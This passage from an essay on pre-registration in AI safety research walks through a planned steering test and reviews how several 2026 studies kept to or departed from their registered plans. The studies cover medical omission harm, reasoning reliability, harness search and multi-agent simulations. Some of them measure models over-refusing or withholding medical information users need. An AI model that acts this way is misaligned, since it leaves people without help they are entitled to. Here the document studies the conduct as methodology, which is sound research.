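| Correction | None for the primary result, because both conditions must hold; Holm's method for three secondary tests, on fraud, weapons and cybercrime prompts |
| Failure | Any other result, with no replacement configuration |
| Wording of a failure | "Inconclusive" if the interval for the gain includes both zero and 5 points; "too small to matter" if it lies entirely below 5 |
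| Publication | Results posted within three months, whatever they are |

Writing the plan also lets researchers check whether the test set is large enough. In the earlier power calculation, 620 harmful prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points if a fifth of the verdicts change. If steering changes 5% of the verdicts on harmless prompts without raising over-refusal on average, it will stay within the over-refusal limit about 92% of the time. The chance of meeting both conditions is about 73%, so a useful intervention would fail about one time in four. A researcher who finds that risk too high can collect more prompts before the test, but not after a disappointing result.

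### When the test as run differs from the plan

A registered plan lets readers compare what the researcher intended to do with what was done. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) makes this easy by listing each registered test beside the test as run. The benchmark uses 60 medical scenarios to measure whether six models leave out information the user needs. A judge scores each answer for "omission harm" from 0 to 4. The first hypothesis was that every model's median score would be above 0.5.

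Gringras's registered plan was to average the scores for each scenario and exclude empty answers. The main analysis instead treats each answer separately and gives empty ones the maximum score of 4. All six models meet the criterion in the main analysis, with p-values of at most 0.00003, but only five meet it under the registered plan, where GPT-5.2 has a p-value of 0.08. Eighteen of GPT-5.2's 125 scores were for empty answers, and including them raised its average from 0.64 to 1.13.

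An empty answer gives the user nothing, so a score of 4 is defensible. But the change favoured the hypothesis. Without the registration, readers wouldn't have known that Gringras had first chosen a different rule. The paper still lists the hypothesis as supported, with the registered result in a note.

Two other departures from the plan may matter more. The plan excluded pilot data from the analysis, but 540 of the 785 main scores came from a pilot run. Gringras had also planned to compare the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, with physicians and revise its instructions if they agreed too little, but instead had two physicians check a second judge. Only seven of the 100 answers they rated also had scores from the main judge. On those seven, the main judge's average was 1.43, while the physicians' averages were 0.14 and 0.00. Seven answers is a small sample, and the physicians used different scoring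 instructions, but the gap suggests that the registered check was worth running.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) repeated an earlier study of how to tell when a model's reasoning is reliable. The method samples five quick answers at each step of the reasoning and measures how much they disagree. According to the earlier study, the final answer is more often right if the disagreement falls at every step, but the size of the total fall doesn't matter.

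The first claim held up. For the main model, accuracy was 9.6 points higher on GSM8K when disagreement fell at every step, and 27.5 points higher on MATH-500. For the second claim, Cochran had registered that the correlation between the total fall in disagreement and correctness would be less than 0.10 in either direction. The correlation met that criterion on GSM8K (−0.018) but not on MATH-500 (0.414). With a vaguer plan, a researcher could have reported only the GSM8K result and called the claim confirmed.

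Cochran had also registered Holm's correction but left it out of the analysis code. Adding it later changed no verdict, since the largest of the four p-values was about 0.00001. Fixing a second mistake did change a verdict. One hypothesis was that a trained filter would make fewer errors than a simple rule when both accepted the same number of answers, but in several comparisons the code let the filter accept more. With that mistake, none of the eight comparisons showed a clear improvement. When Cochran made the numbers equal, as the plan required, the filter met the criterion on both datasets for the main model.

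Such a correction would normally look suspicious because it turned a null result into a success, but the plan shows that Cochran was restoring the intended comparison. Some doubt remains because Cochran had to choose a rule for breaking ties after seeing the first result. Cochran also reports that a registered check with three random seeds never took place.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) responded more strictly to a smaller mistake. They ran four pre-registered studies of automatic searches for better harnesses (the prompts and control code around a model). The fourth study compared searches on examples split 80:20 between two labels with searches on an even split. The harnesses chosen in the uneven searches were worse at recognising the rarer label in all four test comparisons.

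The plan required Xu and Chen to record hashes of the exact prompts before the first call on the replication data. They didn't, and they classified the omission as a deviation only after they knew the results. They therefore label all of the fourth study's results descriptive, meaning that none of them confirms a hypothesis. The missing hashes don't change any score, but without them readers can't check that the prompts stayed the same. In the third study, a forecasting dataset fell 23 rows short of the registered minimum, so Xu and Chen treated it as exploratory.

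Dropping every claim after a clerical error is stricter than most safety tests need. A reasonable compromise is to run the registered analysis whenever still possible, base the main claim on it, and report the revised analysis alongside it with an explanation of the change. By that standard, the first hypothesis in *IatroBench* held for five models, not six.

### Registering between two stages

Researchers often don't know what to predict until they have seen some data. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, therefore registered hypotheses between an exploratory stage and a confirmatory one. The experiments put ten simulated people, all played by a language model, in an increasingly coercive scenario. Some received an extra instruction to refuse harm and protect others.

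In an exploratory study of 150 runs, giving more agents the instruction improved the group's behaviour in English but worsened it in Japanese. Fukui then extended the experiment to 16 languages. In the first stage, either none or all of the agents had the instruction. The second stage added groups in which 30%, 50% or 70% had it. Fukui registered four hypotheses 17 minutes before the second stage began.

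One registered hypothesis concerned "dissociation", an index of the gap between what agents say and what they do. Fukui predicted that the instruction would raise dissociation more in languages from countries where people accept unequal power more readily. The first stage had already shown a correlation of 0.56, and the registered criterion was a correlation above 0.3. With only 16 languages, the correlation between two unrelated quantities would exceed 0.3 about 13% of the time. The final correlation was 0.47, with a p-value of 0.064, and Fukui counts the hypothesis as supported.

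Fukui also pooled both stages in the final analysis of 1,174 runs, so the data that suggested the hypotheses helped to confirm them. For another hypothesis, Fukui grouped the languages by whether the instruction had made behaviour worse in the first stage, then compared the groups on data that included that stage. Chance differences in the first stage would make this test more likely to find a difference. The equivalent mistake in a steering study would be to add the development prompts back into the frozen set before measuring the gain.

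The registration is still useful, because it lets readers see the order of events and discount the results accordingly. It also included the prediction, which failed, that the effects would change sharply once about half the agents had the instruction. The abstract describes all four of the paper's studies as preregistered, but according to the methods section, the first was not.

### What an outsider can verify

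A plan is only as convincing as the evidence of when the researcher wrote it. The main ways to provide that evidence differ in what a reader can check.

| Record | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public registration | The full plan and the date on which the registry received it | That the researcher hadn't already seen the results |
| Time-stamped commit in a public code repository | The exact plan and code, and any later changes | The date, unless a third party recorded it, and that the researcher hadn't seen the results |
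| Private plan with an externally time-stamped hash | That the plan existed by that date, once the researcher releases the unchanged file | That the researcher didn't prepare several plans and release the most convenient one |
| Private plan with no outside record | Nothing about its date | Everything |

A commit is a saved version of the files in a repository. Its date comes from the author's computer, and the author can change it, so commits show what a plan contained more reliably than when it was written. Cochran registered the plan on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, and also kept it in a public repository with the code. Readers can therefore confirm that the plan included Holm's correction and that the code left it out.

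Xu and Chen's first three studies have weaker evidence of when their plans were frozen than the fourth, for which the Open Science Framework recorded the time. For the first three, published hashes let readers check that the released plans match the frozen files, but the freeze times appear only in a private repository.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of open models to answer a question only if their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. Moon fixed five hypotheses before the main run and logged every later change in a chain of hashes, but acknowledges that this private record is "self-attested, not a public preregistration".

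The only outside timestamp dates from after the models had produced their answers but before Moon graded them. It shows that Moon didn't rewrite the plan in response to the grades. It offers less assurance for two hypotheses that needed no grading, because Moon could already have read those results from the models' output probabilities. Moon kept the hash of the original plan but not an exact copy of the file, so nobody can now check the plan against its hash.

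None of these records can prove that a researcher hadn't already run the test in private. A simple extra safeguard is to have a colleague or another organisation keep the frozen prompts and release them only after receiving the plan.

Public registration also helps reveal unpublished results. If a safety team registers six tests and publishes two, outsiders can ask about the other four, which they couldn't do if the plans were private. Gringras, Cochran and Fukui all report registered predictions that failed, as do Hu and Tang in their study of self-improvement loops. But these studies were all published, so we can't tell from them how often researchers register a test and then abandon it.

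### Objections and replies

Researchers tuning an intervention can try anything on the development set and need a plan only before opening the frozen one. Pre-registration therefore slows their exploration only slightly, though some researchers worry about delays, especially when surprising model behaviour turns up by accident. Vaccaro's template also allows decisions that depend on early results, as long as the plan states the rule in advance. For example, a researcher could plan to switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Researchers can still publish unexpected findings, but they have to label them exploratory.

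Pre-registration still has some drawbacks. A researcher may have to report an analysis that later looks like a poor choice, as Vaccaro acknowledges. Planning also takes time, and in a 2023 working paper Horton, Filippas and Manning questioned its value when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it easier to keep searching until something works. Where good new prompts are just as easy to get, repeating the test on fresh ones would be even better than a plan. In safety research, though, they are often scarce, and a set is no longer fresh after it has been used.

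A pre-registered plan is still useful when the code is public. Anyone can rerun the experiment, but published code usually reproduces only the final version, so readers can't tell from it how many judges, prompts or exclusion rules the researcher tried first.

Plans can also be vague, or researchers can write them after seeing pilot results. Registering numbers and code addresses the vagueness. "We will test whether steering improves safety" rules out almost nothing, whereas the plan above leaves little room for reinterpretation. Pilot results are harder to deal with because a steering plan has to come after the development results, which determine the configuration. The researcher should therefore disclose those results. Vaccaro would require researchers to state how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results influenced their hypotheses. This relies on honesty, but making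 a false statement in a public record is riskier for researchers than saying nothing.

The most serious limitation of pre-registration is that it can't fix a poor measure. Fukui's dissociation index goes up when agents use more protective language and less sexual language. The instruction asked agents to protect others and refuse exploitation, so it would tend to raise the index even without any dissociation. The index rose in 15 of 16 languages, but registering a prediction that it would rise doesn't make it a good measure of dissociation.

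A study can follow its pre-registered plan and still have a faulty baseline or test pipeline. In one of Xu and Chen's studies, two harnesses raised the test accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 34 points, and the gain appeared again on separate data. But the model scored only 54.0% and 54.5% with the harnesses, and giving the same answer to every question would have scored 53.9%. In the earlier search that prompted their work, the software had been sending the correct answers to the model, and repeating the test through the same software didn't expose the fault. When Xu and Chen deliberately introduced faults into other tests, repetition reproduced the false result in 9 of 20 cases they could evaluate.

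Researchers can register checks on the measurement as well as the main test. For a steering intervention, these could include a simple baseline, a human review of the discordant prompts and a second judge. The plan should also state what happens if a check fails, because otherwise the researchers can explain the failure away.

A narrow test set needs a similar remedy. If all 620 harmful prompts come from one benchmark, a registered success applies only to prompts like those. The researcher can add a second source and commit to reporting both results. Vaccaro goes further and suggests registering a set of models, prompts and settings, with a rule for combining the results. For a safety claim, that rule could be to use the worst result in the set, so that a large gain on familiar prompts can't offset a loss on adversarial ones.
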